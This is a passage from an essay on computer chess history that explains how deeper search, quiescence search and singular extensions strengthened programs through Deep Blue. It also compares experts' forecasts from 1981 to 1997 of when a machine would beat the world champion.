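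Later researchers used larger samples. Bruce Burns of Michigan State University compared players' rankings at normal chess with their rankings at blitz, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. ScienceBlog's *Chess masters are quick on the trigger* presents his work as a sign that split-second intuition makes a chess master. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) tested the Dreyfuses' theory and a rival one by having 63 players, from candidate masters to world-class players, evaluate chess problems. Researchers still disagree about how to explain intuition. *Expertise and Intuition*, a comparison of three theories, finds problems in both Dreyfus's account and Simon's.

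Like de Groot's tests, all this work involved only people. But Levy had already reported in his 1984 column that the best programs had beaten international masters and grandmasters several times at blitz, a form of fast chess. Chess 4.7 once beat Robert Hübner of West Germany, then one of the ten highest-ranked players in the world. If fast chess depends mostly on intuition, programs without any should have done especially badly at it.

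Levy explained that blitz players often overlook tactics, and a rough calculation supports him. Blitz allows about 7.5 seconds a move, compared with about three minutes in a tournament, so a program has 1/24 of the time. If each extra ply multiplies the work by six, as it did for Deep Thought, the program searches less than two plies shallower. A human player loses nearly all the time he would have used to check his first impression. Kaplan's intuition may have been as good as the Dreyfuses believed, but a master playing on intuition alone is easier for a program to beat.

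### Programs that win by searching

Whether Deep Blue disproved the Dreyfuses' 1984 prediction depends on what they meant by a program "using rules extracted from experts." If the phrase covers any program whose evaluation function draws on strong players' knowledge, the prediction was wrong by 1997. If it covers only programs that do little more than apply experts' rules, Deep Blue is not a counterexample, since it owed much of its strength to search.

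The narrower reading protects the prediction but undermines the brothers' use of chess to support it. Cray Blitz also relied heavily on search, and they presented its loss to Levy as another case of a program failing to match the experts. If that loss is evidence for their claim, a win by a program that relies on search must be evidence against it.

Programs also had early successes against world champions in other games. In July 1979 a backgammon program by Berliner beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, by seven games to one, though Berliner admitted that his program had been luckier with the dice. In 1981 an Othello program from Levy's company won a game against the world champion, Hiroshi Inoue, though one game proves little. The Dreyfuses named backgammon among the games that expert systems played but did not mention the Villa match.

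Two years later, the brothers used broader wording in a magazine article, *Why Computers May Never Think like People* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1986). They asked why the public did not know that "computers used as logic machines cannot attain the skill level of expert human beings," and answered that researchers had too much at stake in protecting the field's image. Their claim covers only "logic machines," so computers that work in some other way, such as by recognizing patterns, might still reach expert level. Deep Blue contradicts the claim because it played by applying the rules of chess, adding up scores and comparing them.

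## How deeper search produced strong chess, 1973 to 1997

Deeper search lets a program that mostly counts pieces avoid some strategic weaknesses. Its formula contains few of the ideas that players talk about, such as weak pawns, misplaced pieces and plans for the ending. But a player worries about a weak pawn mainly because he may lose it, so even a program that only counts pieces will avoid the weakness if its search reaches the position in which the pawn is gone. Most of the skeptics overlooked this effect, which explains much of the improvement in chess programs between 1973 and 1997.

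### How a weak pawn becomes a lost pawn

Suppose White has a king on d4 and pawns on a4 and h2, and Black has a king on e7 and pawns on a5 and h7. (Letters run from left to right as White sees the board, and numbers count up from White's side.) Material is equal, and no pawn can defend another. The a-pawns block each other, and White's king is closer to Black's a-pawn than Black's king is. If nothing stops it, White's king will go to c5 and b5 and take that pawn on its third move.

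It is Black's turn, and the program playing Black evaluates positions only by counting material. The table shows what a six-ply search finds.

| Black's move | A likely continuation | Material after six plies |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn to h5 | White king to c5, Black king to d7, White king to b5, Black king to c7, White king takes a5 | White is a pawn ahead |
| King to d7 | White king to c5, Black king to c7, White king to b5, Black king to b7, White king takes a5 | White is a pawn ahead |
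| King to d6 | White king to c4, Black king to c6, and then pawn moves on the h-file | Equal |

Black's other moves fail the same way as the first two. At five plies or fewer, the program gives every move the same score. A six-ply search shows that moving the king to d6 is the only move that doesn't lose a pawn. A strong player would pick it at a glance and explain that Black's king must face White's king to keep it away from the weak pawn. The program makes the same move without any rule about weak pawns or king placement.

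Winning an isolated pawn usually takes longer in the middle of a game, because the attacker has to bring up several pieces before the defender runs out of ways to protect it. Shannon's half-point penalty for an isolated pawn is a rough forecast of its loss. A deeper search replaces some of these forecasts with the actual result, so a crude evaluation after a deep search can work as well as a refined one after a shallow search.

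Some strategic faults take too long to show up for deeper search to find them. Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote the program Phoenix, argued in his contribution to Levinson, Hsu and colleagues (1991), *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence*, that it was still very easy to set up a position that even a computer a thousand times faster would misunderstand completely. He was probably right, because a thousandfold increase in speed adds fewer than four plies. In the same paper, Tony Marsland described blocked positions in which a player can make progress only by giving up material for a much later gain. Levy's slow strategy against Chess 4.7 relied on the same weakness.

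### Stopping the search in the right place

Berliner had argued in 1973 that the horizon effect would keep programs of this kind below master level. Hsu and colleagues gave a simple example of the effect. A program searching eight plies finds a line that wins a knight for a pawn, which it scores as +2. On the ninth ply the opponent wins the knight back, so the true score is −1, but the program heads for the line because its search stops at the eighth ply.

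Programmers dealt with this kind of error by adding a quiescence search. When the main search reaches its last ply, the program keeps searching, usually only captures, until no profitable capture remains. Since the rules rarely force a player into a losing exchange, the program uses the current score or the result of the best capture, whichever is better for the player to move. In the example, it would find the recapture, replace +2 with −1, and look for another line. These extra searches stay fairly small because most positions offer few captures. Shannon had already recommended following exchanges to their end, and according to van den Herik, Alan Turing stressed the same idea in a 1953 paper.

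A quiescence search does not help much when the threat is slower than an immediate capture. A bishop with no safe square may survive for several moves, long enough for the program to push the loss past the last ply it searches, as with the knight in Levy's example.

Hash tables, like Mac Hack's table of scored positions, also save work by letting a program reuse the score of a position it has already reached. If three White moves and three Black moves don't interfere with one another, the players can make them in 3! × 3! = 36 orders. All 36 lines reach the same position, and a program without a table would score it 36 times. Hsu and colleagues thought the tables helped even more by making alpha-beta pruning more effective. The program can store the best move it found in a position and try that move first when it searches the position again to a greater depth.

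This works especially well with iterative deepening, in which the program searches to one ply, then two, then three, until its time runs out. The repetition adds little work. If each ply multiplies the work by six, all the shallower searches together take about 1/6 + 1/36 + 1/216 and so on, or a fifth, of the work of the last one. They also give the program the good guesses at the best move that alpha-beta pruning needs. Van den Herik traces the idea to J. J. Scott in 1969 and reports that several teams rediscovered it, including the programmers of Kaissa and of the Chess 4 series.

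After the 1986 North American computer championship, Hsu found another way to extend the search. He and three other graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University had entered ChipTest, a machine they had built in seven weeks from parts worth at most $1,000. He noticed that two of the other programs had played into lines in which every move was forced, and that neither had searched far enough to know who would come out ahead, so the winner was lucky. Hsu proposed that when one reply is much better than all the others, the machine should search that line more deeply. He called this a singular extension.

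The method works well for the trapped bishop. As the loss gets closer, the defender has fewer good replies, until only one is left at each turn. The machine extends the search at each of these turns, so it can follow the line until the bishop is captured. In one game it announced a checkmate within 19 moves (37 plies), far beyond the depth it could reach in ordinary lines. With singular extensions and a speed of 400,000 to 500,000 positions a second, ChipTest won every game at the 1987 championship, including one against Cray Blitz, the reigning computer world champion.

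Dreyfus had doubted that anyone could write rules for picking out the lines that matter. A singular extension is a modest rule of this kind. It uses only scores that the search has already produced, so the programmer does not need to define danger or importance. Mac Hack never examined the moves its generator left out, but a full-width program with singular extensions still searches the other moves to the usual depth, and a badly chosen extension only wastes time.

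### What an extra ply was worth

Hsu and colleagues divided chess programmers into an "emulation camp," who wanted computers to play as people do, and an "engineering camp," who would use whatever worked. Most early theorists belonged to the emulation camp. The engineering camp took over in the 1970s, when programmers noticed that ratings rose almost in a straight line with search depth, by about 200 points for each extra ply. Under the Elo formula, a program should therefore score about 76 percent against an otherwise identical program that searches one ply less.

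In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin rewrote Northwestern University's chess program as Chess 4.0, the leading example of a program that examined every legal move. Chess 4.0 and its successors dominated the decade. Cray Blitz at first searched only selected moves, but its programmers found that the time this saved was often not worth the risk of discarding a good move. They switched to searching every move once they had a faster computer. In 1980 Belle beat the program Chaos in a play-off for the world computer championship. Marsland, in his chapter of a book that Thompson (1990) introduced, called this win perhaps the best evidence to that point that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. He added that artificial intelligence researchers had been slow to accept the idea.

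Ken Thompson, who built Belle with Joe Condon, tested the effect of search depth by making Belle play against itself. The two sides had the same evaluation function and differed only in how far they searched, so the effect of depth could be isolated, which can't be done from a play-off between two different programs. In his first experiment, published in 1982, each version from three to seven plies played 20 games against the version that searched one ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored 5½ out of 20 against the five-ply version. By the Elo formula, these scores correspond to leads of about 240 and 170 rating points for the deeper version. In the second experiment, published in 1983, six versions searching four to nine plies all played one another, for 300 games in total.

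*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects the results of these and later experiments. The programmers of TechMate and Zugzwang varied search time or speed instead of depth.

| Program | Year | Range tested | Games in each match | Average gain in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | 3 to 8 plies | 20 | 246 per ply |
| Belle | 1983 | 4 to 9 plies | 20 | 217 per ply |
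| TechMate | 1988 | Longer and shorter times | 32 or more | 156 per doubling of time |
| Hitech | 1990 | 4 to 9 plies | 16 | 195 per ply |
| Lotech | 1990 | 4 to 9 plies | 16 | 232 per ply |
| Zugzwang | 1994 | Nine doublings of speed | 50 | 109 per doubling |
| Phoenix | 1996 | 3 to 9 plies | 20 | 228 per ply |
| The Turk | 1997 | 3 to 9 plies | 80 | 200 per ply |

If each extra ply takes six times the work, it requires about 2.6 doublings of speed, so Zugzwang's figure per doubling comes to about 280 points a ply. Berliner had moved far from his 1973 argument against such programs when he and his team built Hitech. Lotech, a version of Hitech with less chess knowledge, gained more from each extra ply than Hitech did. That would be expected if search makes up for missing knowledge, but 16 games a match are too few to establish it.

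Heinz thought that none of these experiments had enough games to measure the gains reliably. His formula for the standard error of a score w over n games is √(w(1 − w)/n). In the match where the five-ply Belle scored 14½ out of 20, w is 0.725 and the standard error is about 0.10. The 95 percent range for the true score is then 0.53 to 0.92, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 20 to 430 points. The deeper version won in program after program, which was enough to show that depth helped, but the results could not show whether the tenth ply helped as much as the fifth.

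Matches between versions of one program that search to different depths may also exaggerate how much an extra ply helped against people. Both versions have the same faults in their evaluation function, so the shallower one can't exploit those faults as a grandmaster can.

### Diminishing returns

The gain from each ply has to shrink eventually, because no player can do better than perfect play. Researchers had already found diminishing returns in checkers and Othello. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues noted in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (1997) that chess seemed to be an exception, because the deeper version of a program kept scoring about 80 percent. They argued that returns were diminishing in chess too, but that two features of the experiments hid the effect. Programs made many errors at every depth, and games between two versions of one program were unusually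 long, which gave the deeper version more chances to profit from a mistake. Junghanns and Schaeffer also called the apparent straight line misleading in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (1997).

Heinz was not convinced by their statistics, so he ran a much larger experiment with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs. Each version played one that searched one ply less deeply, in matches of 1,050 to 3,000 games. The opponents played every opening twice, once with each color. To check that the openings were fair, he also ran 2,500 games between two identical eight-ply versions, and White scored 51.4 percent.

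| Depths | Games | Won by the deeper version | Drawn | Score of the deeper version | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56% | 31% | 71% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 55% | 36% | 73% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 49% | 40% | 69% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 44% | 45% | 66% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41% | 48% | 66% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38% | 51% | 64% | 101 |
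| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 36% | 52% | 62% | 84 |

The gain from an extra ply fell by half between the seventh ply and the twelfth. The version searching one ply deeper lost roughly one game in nine at every depth, but more of its wins became draws as depth increased. As the shallower version improved, it made fewer mistakes for the deeper one to exploit. Heinz concluded with 95 percent confidence that the gains from nine plies upward were smaller than those from six to eight. Haworth later recalculated the confidence levels and found stronger support for this conclusion than Heinz had claimed. The experiment covered only one program, however, and even its largest gain was below 200 points, so the gain per ply may depend a good deal on the program.

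Researchers also measured how often a program changes its chosen move when it searches deeper. In 1997 Robert Hyatt and Monroe Newborn had the program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies. At each depth from 9 to 14 plies, Crafty switched to a move it had not chosen at any shallower depth in about 15 to 17 percent of the positions, and this rate hardly declined as depth increased. Heinz (1998) repeated the test with his own program, DarkThought, and got similar results.

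These findings seem to conflict with the match results because they are based on how often a program changes its move, and switching from one good move to a slightly better one may not affect the result of the game. Guid and Bratko (2007) tested three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that diminishing returns depended on how good the position was for one side and on the quality of the program's evaluation function.

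### The rule applied to Deep Blue

Strong players seldom played serious games against machines. Regan observed in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that designers therefore had to forecast a machine's strength on the human scale before they could test it, and the rule of 200 points per extra ply let them do so. Hsu and colleagues used it in 1990 to predict a rating of 3400 for a machine that examined a billion positions a second. Deep Thought examined 750,000, so the new machine would be about 1,333 times as fast. At a factor of six per ply, that speed would add 4.0 plies, or 800 points, to Deep Thought's level of about 2600.

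Deep Blue was slower than they had planned. It averaged about 200 million positions a second, according to Hsu, in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*. The calculation goes as follows, with Deep Thought's official rating of 2552 as the starting point:

1. 200 million divided by 750,000 is about 267.
2. 6^3.1 is about 260, so this speed is worth about 3.1 extra plies.
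3. 3.1 plies at 200 points each come to 620 points.
4. 2552 + 620 gives a predicted rating of about 3,170.

Kasparov was rated about 2,795 in 1997. The rule predicted a rating of 3,170 for Deep Blue, and a player with that rating should score about 90 percent against Kasparov, or 5.4 points out of six. Deep Blue won the match 3½ to 2½, a score of 58 percent, which suggests a rating of roughly 2,850, about 58 points above Kasparov's. The rule's estimate was therefore about 320 points too high.

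Part of the difference arises because Deep Thought's 2552 was a US rating, while Kasparov's 2795 came from the international list, and a player's rating can differ between the two. Hsu and colleagues put their predicted 3400 at 500 points above Kasparov's record, which implies a record of about 2900, but he had just reached 2800 on the international list. If US ratings at that level were about 100 points higher, Deep Blue's result was worth about 2950 on the US scale, and the gap shrinks to about 220 points.

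Diminishing returns could account for the rest. In three minutes Deep Thought examined about 135 million positions, or between 10 and 11 plies if each ply multiplies the number of positions by six. Deep Blue's extra plies were therefore roughly the eleventh to the fourteenth, and at the edge of that range Fritz gained only 84 to 101 points a ply. At 90 points each, 3.1 plies add about 280 points, which gives a rating of about 2,830. This is now too low on the American scale, so the figures for Fritz don't transfer exactly. Still, they show that extending a straight line from the results of shallow searches was bound to overestimate the gain from deeper ones.

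Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second on 480 chess chips working at once, which gave it less depth than the same speed on one chip would have. When many chips start on different moves together, some examine positions that a single fast chip, taking the moves in turn, would have pruned. Hsu also estimated that Deep Blue sustained only about a fifth of the chips' combined peak speed.

Six games also give a very rough measure of Deep Blue's strength. Half a point more would have raised its performance rating to about 2915, and half a point less would have lowered it to 2795, equal to Kasparov's rating.

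The size of the error also depends on the starting point. Hsu (1999) wrote in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that one of his original aims was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second and had a rating of about 2200 when it became a master. Deep Blue was about 1,250 times as fast, which corresponds to 4.0 more plies and a predicted rating of about 3,000, much closer to the result. Deep Thought had already done better than its speed alone would suggest, probably because of its singular extensions and other improvements, so a forecast based on its rating starts too high.

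### Whether search was enough

Hsu and colleagues wrote that Deep Thought "sees far but notices little." Its evaluation function had about 120 adjustable weights for features such as the placement of pieces, the support pawns gave one another, and rooks on open files. The team set these weights using 900 master games rather than asking grandmasters to choose them. They assumed that the move a master played usually led to a better position than the alternatives. Andreas Nowatzyk wrote a program that looked for the weights that fitted these preferences with the smallest average squared error. It took a few days, whereas adjusting the weights one at a time would have taken years.

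Hsu wrote in the 1991 panel paper that he distrusted direct advice because capable players had revised Deep Thought's evaluation function several times without much improvement, and had sometimes made the machine play worse. His experience gives some support to the Dreyfus brothers' argument that experts cannot state the rules they play by. The team instead took its information from the moves masters made, so no master had to explain his play.

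The resulting evaluation was about as good as those of Hitech and Cray Blitz, by the team's own estimate, and worse than those of the best commercial machines. This limited what Deep Thought could do against the strongest players. Hsu later described it as a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches. A tournament opponent meets the machine only once, but a grandmaster in a serious match can study its mistakes and steer the next game toward them. Hsu therefore included the warning "Speed alone might not be enough" in his slides on the design of Deep Blue.

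The Deep Blue team set out to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, plus terms for every known weakness of computers. They also left connections for extra hardware in case new weaknesses appeared. Computing so many terms for each position would normally slow the search, so Hsu split each chip's evaluation into two stages. A fast evaluation added up the largest terms, such as material and piece placement, in one clock cycle. If that score was so high or low that the remaining terms could not matter, the chip went on to the next position. Otherwise it ran a slow evaluation, which scanned the board one column at a time and took eleven more cycles. Each chip also held tables for simple endings, such as king and rook against king and pawn.

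By the builders' count, the finished chip recognized about 8,000 patterns, each with its own value. The American grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked with the team and, with three other grandmasters, Nick de Firmian, John Fedorowicz and Miguel Illescas, prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand. Deep Blue also used a database of 700,000 games between strong players to give small bonuses to moves that had worked well. It had stored results for every ending with five or fewer pieces on the board. It therefore played many of its first moves from human preparation and could play some late endings without calculation.

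It is hard to say how much the more complex evaluation added, because nobody published a match between Deep Blue and a version of itself with a simpler one. A comparison with the earlier Deep Thought gives a rough idea. A single Deep Blue chip examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, about as many as the six-processor Deep Thought that lost two games to Kasparov in 1989. Hsu thought that one chip played like a strong grandmaster, and possibly like one of the world's best. If he was right, a good part of the improvement over the 1989 machine came from better evaluation and a better-managed search, though the earlier machine also suffered from software defects. Between 1991 and 1995, before the new chips had played a match, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane improved Deep Thought's successor, Deep Thought 2, from the level of an average grandmaster to more than 2600 on the international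 rating list.

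## What program builders and tournament players expected, 1982 to 1996

Chess programmers and the masters who came to watch the programs compete knew the machines better than Euwe or Smyslov did. Most of them expected a computer to beat the world champion eventually, though their predicted dates differed by decades. Their forecasts are the natural comparison for the skeptics' record.

### Los Angeles, 1981

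After the last round of a North American computer chess championship, some of the participants discussed when a program might become world champion. Softline magazine printed their guesses in January 1982, before that year's championship in Dallas, so the guesses must come from the 1981 tournament in Los Angeles, which Belle won.

Monroe Newborn, who wrote McGill University's program Ostrich, said a program could beat any player within five years. Michael Valvo, an international master, expected it to take about ten. Dan and Kathe Spracklen, who wrote the home-computer program Sargon, predicted fifteen, which was only a year short. Ken Thompson, the co-builder of Belle, thought it would take more than twenty. A few people said it would never happen, but the most common view was that it would happen by 2000 or shortly afterward.

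Thompson had the strongest program but gave the latest date of anyone named. In *John McCarthy and computer chess*, a post on the discussion network Usenet, mclure (1981) reported that Thompson thought brute force might have hit a "brick wall" and expected a computer champion in 25 to 30 years. mclure added that Belle and Cray Blitz were barely masters, and might not hold even that level once human masters studied their games. mclure expected a champion in 25 to 40 years, which would combine the programs' tactical skill with tens or hundreds of thousands of stored patterns that told it which lines to skip. Deep Blue recognized about 8,000 patterns, but it used them to score positions, not to skip lines.

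Some builders also believed that search depth had a physical limit. In *Re*, a reply in a Usenet discussion of brute-force programs, Gillogly (1981) put the limit for his program TECH at about 13 plies. Reaching that depth would take about 400,000 parallel processors, and he recalled that the speed of light would limit a larger machine, because signals take time to travel between processors. He gave Thompson's figure as 11 plies.

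Gillogly also reported that TECH, which played at class D level, gained about 80 rating points when he added half an hour to its two hours for 50 moves. He expected such gains to level off a few classes higher. The 80-point gain looks too high. Each extra ply took TECH about five times as much work, so 25 percent more time let it search only about a seventh of a ply deeper. At that rate, a whole ply would add nearly 600 points, about three times what Thompson measured with Belle.

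The limit of 13 plies depended on the hardware Gillogly had in mind. If each additional ply takes six times as much work as the last, Deep Blue searched between 13 and 14 plies in three minutes with only 480 chess chips.

### San Francisco, 1984

According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts at the Association for Computing Machinery's October 1984 conference in San Francisco could not agree on whether a computer would ever defeat the top human chess player.

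The North American championship, held alongside the conference, offered evidence for both sides. In *Blitz Blasts Best*, Marsland (1984) put the two highest-rated programs, Cray Blitz and Belle, at 2200 and the average entrant above 1850. The world champion, Anatoly Karpov, was rated about 2700, and a player rated 500 points lower would expect to score about one point in 19 games against him. But Valvo, the commentator, sometimes had to admit that a computer's move was better than his own suggestion.

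In the last round, the program Nuchess reached an easily won ending against Cray Blitz, and a Nuchess win would have produced a five-way tie for first place. Nuchess calculated that it could win by exchanging pieces until only kings and pawns remained, but it was wrong about which pawns would promote. Marsland suggested that the program might have failed to account for a pawn's ability to advance two squares on its first move, or even for whose turn it was. Cray Blitz won the game and the title.

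### Levy's line to 1994

In 1986 David Levy graphed the ratings of chess programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the trend to the world champion's level, which gave a date of 1994. The graph probably comes from *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (Levy, 1986).

A simpler version of the calculation gives a similar date. Mac Hack was rated 1493 at the end of 1967, and Levy gave the best program of 1983 a rating of 2203. A straight line through those two points rises about 45 points a year and reaches 2720, Kasparov's rating at the start of 1986, in late 1994 or early 1995. By 1997 Kasparov's rating had risen to 2795, which the line reaches in 1996.

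The projected date depends a good deal on the starting point. Levy's figures rise by about 70 points a year between 1978 and 1983, and at that rate they would reach 2720 by about 1991. The slower, longer trend was more accurate, since Deep Blue's result of about 2850 in 1997 works out to an average gain of 46 points a year from 1983.

### The Edmonton poll of 1989

Levy and Newborn published a larger set of forecasts in their 1991 book *How Computers Play Chess*, including estimates from 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 world computer championship in Edmonton. Albillo (1997), in *How computers play chess*, describes the book as offering insight into "just when computers will beat the world's best humans." Jay Whitley summarized the estimates on Usenet in 1993 (Phelps and Whitley, 1993, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*).

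Whitley gave the average as 2005 among those who named a year, and the median as apparently 2000. He also listed five individual answers:

- Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Thought's chess chip, said 1994.
- Larry Kaufman, an international master who also worked on chess programs, said 1995.
- Robert Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz, said 2000.
- Levy said 2014.
- David Cahlander said never.

An average can't include "never," and a few very late dates can raise it. The median avoids both problems if "never" counts as later than any year. In that case, about half of the 43 expected a computer to win by 2000, regardless of how many of the others thought it would never happen.

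Hsu had reason to be confident. Game AI Forum's *6th World Computer Chess Championship* lists Deep Thought in first place at Edmonton with five wins in five games. Cray Blitz came third with 3½ points.

Levy's forecast of 2014, made only months before he lost to Deep Thought, was twenty years later than the date on his own graph. He may not have fully trusted the trend, since he had complained in 1984 that most programmers were working on the wrong lines. His vaguest forecast was his most accurate. A 1978 article in The Spectator, evidently by Levy because its author had just played a match against Chess 4.7, said that the champion might well be a program "within a decade or two." Deep Blue won in the nineteenth year.

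### Forecasts for the next machine

The Deep Thought team became more optimistic after Edmonton. In 1990 Hsu and colleagues wrote that their next machine, with its greater speed and other planned improvements, would beat the world champion "perhaps as soon as 1992." This forecast was partly about how soon they could build the machine. They expected it to play its first game in 1992, but Deep Blue did not meet Kasparov until 1996, and even the faster 1997 version reached only about a fifth of the planned speed. Leinecker's short magazine item *Deep Thought* (1990) reports that Jim Adams of the ACM expected a computer world champion within four years.

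Thompson had also changed his tone since 1981. In May 1990 he described chess in *ComputerChess History* as "steadily yielding to the onslaught of technology," but he did not forecast a date (Thompson, 1990).

*Speculation*, part of a study of chess on parallel computers (Robinson, 1995), gives a more cautious estimate of how strong a machine could be within five years, starting from Deep Thought in 1990. Faster chips might increase speed by a factor of 30 and a thousand processors by a further factor of 250, for a total of 3.75 billion positions a second. Each doubling of speed adds only about 40 rating points above 2500, according to what Robinson calls a naive extrapolation of Thompson's results, so the machine's rating would be near 3000.

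Forty points per doubling of speed is about 100 points a ply, half the usual 200. Deep Blue was about 267 times as fast as Deep Thought, or eight doublings, which would have added some 320 points to Deep Thought's 2552. The resulting forecast of about 2870 is much closer to Deep Blue's actual result than the 3170 given by the 200-point rule. Robinson still warned that the best grandmasters might frustrate such a machine with very deep positional play, and recalled the overconfidence of the computer scientists who had lost bets to Levy.

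Two members of a 1991 panel were less hopeful about a match against the champion. Tony Marsland, writing in Levinson and colleagues, thought it reasonable to assume that the champion would lose an informal game within ten years and a twelve-game match within 25. He expected the first losses to come from lapses of concentration, and later ones from players accepting that they could no longer compete with computers, as runners had accepted that they could not compete with trains. Jonathan Schaeffer believed that conventional methods would be inadequate to beat the champion in a match "for a long time to come." Deep Blue won such a match six years later, relying mainly on a faster version of those methods.

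### Why Hyatt moved his date back

Whitley asked Hyatt in March 1993 whether he still expected a computer to win in 2000. Hyatt replied that the solution was further away than most people had believed a few years earlier, and that 2010 to 2020 might be the right decade.

His main example was the isolated passed pawn. A passed pawn has no enemy pawn in front of it or on the neighboring files, so only pieces can stop it from advancing to become a queen. If it is also isolated, only pieces can defend it. Such a pawn may win the game or be a burden, and the player has to judge whether he can safely advance it, can at least hold it, or will lose it.

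Hyatt found it fairly easy to judge whether to create an isolated passed pawn, but his program could not search deep enough to cover creating the pawn, moving both sides' pieces to their best squares and what followed. A fixed bonus for such pawns did not work either. In a tournament two weeks earlier, the program had a solid position as Black and created an isolated passed pawn on the c-file. Its evaluation rose, but its pieces became so tied up defending the pawn that it was lucky to draw. In other games it had created the same kind of pawn and won.

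Hyatt described another program that gave a large bonus for a rook on the seventh rank, which he considered a good rule because a rook there normally attacks the opponent's pawns. In one game there were no pawns there to attack, but the program kept its rook there until it was too late to use it elsewhere.

Hyatt thought rules of this kind would get programs past masters and perhaps international masters. He expected Kasparov and Karpov to see through the rules if they could survive the programs' tactics, and he believed they could. He conceded that Deep Blue's tactics might become nearly overwhelming if it searched 14 plies deep, but doubted it would search that deep. By a rough estimate it came close, searching 13 to 14 plies, not counting the extra depth it gave to forcing lines.

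His technical point was sound, and the Deep Blue team's efforts to add chess knowledge suggest they agreed that it was important. But his conclusion that the champion was safe for at least another 17 years depended on how often such positions arise and how well a human opponent exploits them. A program can regularly misjudge passed pawns and still win a match if the champion makes enough other mistakes.

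### López-Ortiz on his own mistake

Before the 1997 match, the computer scientist Alex López-Ortiz predicted that nobody would build a machine to beat Kasparov before 2000, provided Kasparov could study its games against other grandmasters. Under those conditions, he thought the Deep Blue team might succeed between 2000 and 2010. He also gave 2022 as an outer date, because it would be 70 years since someone had first predicted success "sometime in the next decade." After the match, he explained why his forecast had failed.

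His first explanation was that he had overestimated human players. Books of annotated grandmaster games had led him to believe that blunders were rare and that most errors were deep and subtle. When people later checked such games with computers, they found more simple mistakes than he had expected. Hyatt's forecast may have had the same problem, since a programmer sees his own program's errors every day and the champion's much less often.

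López-Ortiz's second explanation was that he had not allowed for how much harder the teams would work as they came close to beating the champion. A trend line does not account for this extra effort either, although the effort may be part of why the line keeps rising.

His forecast is partly defensible because it included a condition about studying the machine's games, and Kasparov did not have Deep Blue's recent games in 1997. López-Ortiz later pointed to the 2002 match that Vladimir Kramnik, the next champion, drew against Deep Fritz, a commercial program he had been able to study. The draw supports the forecast a little, but Deep Fritz was a different program and Kramnik a different player.

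### The errors in years

The table shows how far each forecast date was from 1997. A minus sign means the date was too early, and a plus sign means it was too late.

| When | Forecaster | Date given | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Newborn | By 1986 | −11 |
| 1981 | Valvo | About 1991 | −6 |
| 1981 | The Spracklens | About 1996 | −1 |
| 1981 | Most common view | 2000 or shortly after | +3 or slightly more |
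| 1981 | Thompson | 2006 to 2011 | +9 to +14 |
| 1981 | mclure | 2006 to 2021 | +9 to +24 |
| 1986 | Levy's graph | 1994 | −3 |
| 1989 | Hsu | 1994 | −3 |
| 1989 | Kaufman | 1995 | −2 |
| 1989 | Hyatt | 2000 | +3 |
| 1989 | Median of 43 | About 2000 | +3 |
| 1989 | Average of those naming a year | 2005 | +8 |
| 1989 | Levy | 2014 | +17 |
| 1989 | Cahlander | Never | No date |
| 1990 | Hsu and colleagues | 1992 at the earliest | −5 |
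| 1990 | Adams | By 1994 | −3 |
| 1991 | Marsland | Match lost by 2016 | Right, with 19 years to spare |
| 1993 | Hyatt | 2010 to 2020 | +13 to +23 |
| Before May 1997 | López-Ortiz | 2000 to 2010 | +3 to +13 |

The typical guess was about 2000 in both 1981 and 1989, so even 16 years ahead it was only about three years off. Individual guesses were much worse. Thompson, Levy and Hyatt knew as much about computer chess as anyone, and each gave a date at least nine years too late. Hsu's dates were too early, but he was describing a machine that he later built.

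These forecasts are a poor sample of expert opinion. The 43 people at Edmonton had chosen to attend a computer chess championship, so they were probably more hopeful than most chess masters or computer scientists. The Los Angeles participants were talking together, so their guesses were not independent. Whitley picked out only five of the 43 answers, including the extreme "never," and did not say how the players' answers differed from the programmers'. A few people also made more than one of the forecasts, at different dates.

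The question Whitley copied from the book, when a program would "defeat the human World Champion," was also unclear, and other readers immediately asked whether it meant one game or a match. Don Wedding guessed 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match, and Roy Eassa guessed 1993 and 2003. Paul Rubin also guessed 1996 for a game, but thought a match would never happen because no champion would agree to one after losing a game to a machine. Deep Blue won a game in February 1996, as Wedding and Rubin had predicted, but Kasparov still agreed to another match the next year.

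Hyatt, who had answered the original poll, believed the question meant a match. He said it left out the words "become the world champion" only because the international chess federation would not have sanctioned a title match with a computer. He thought the best programs were 200 to 300 points below Kasparov and could be expected to win at least one game out of twenty. This is consistent with the Elo formula, which gives them between three and five points in a match of that length. If some of the 43 had a single game in mind, they would have given earlier dates than they would have for a match.

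Whitley set a higher standard, a computer "demonstrably SUPERIOR" to the champion, which the 1997 match did not clearly meet. In *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess*, written after Kasparov's loss, Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of predictions and placed Deep Blue among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Karpov and Anand, but did not claim that it was the strongest. Champions drew matches with commercial programs in 2002 and 2003, and Kramnik lost one decisively in 2006. Measured from 2006, the average Edmonton prediction, 2005, was one year too early and the median was six years too early. Levy's predicted date of 2014 was eight years too late, compared with seventeen when measured from 1997.

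## Garry Kasparov's forecasts, 1988 to early 1997

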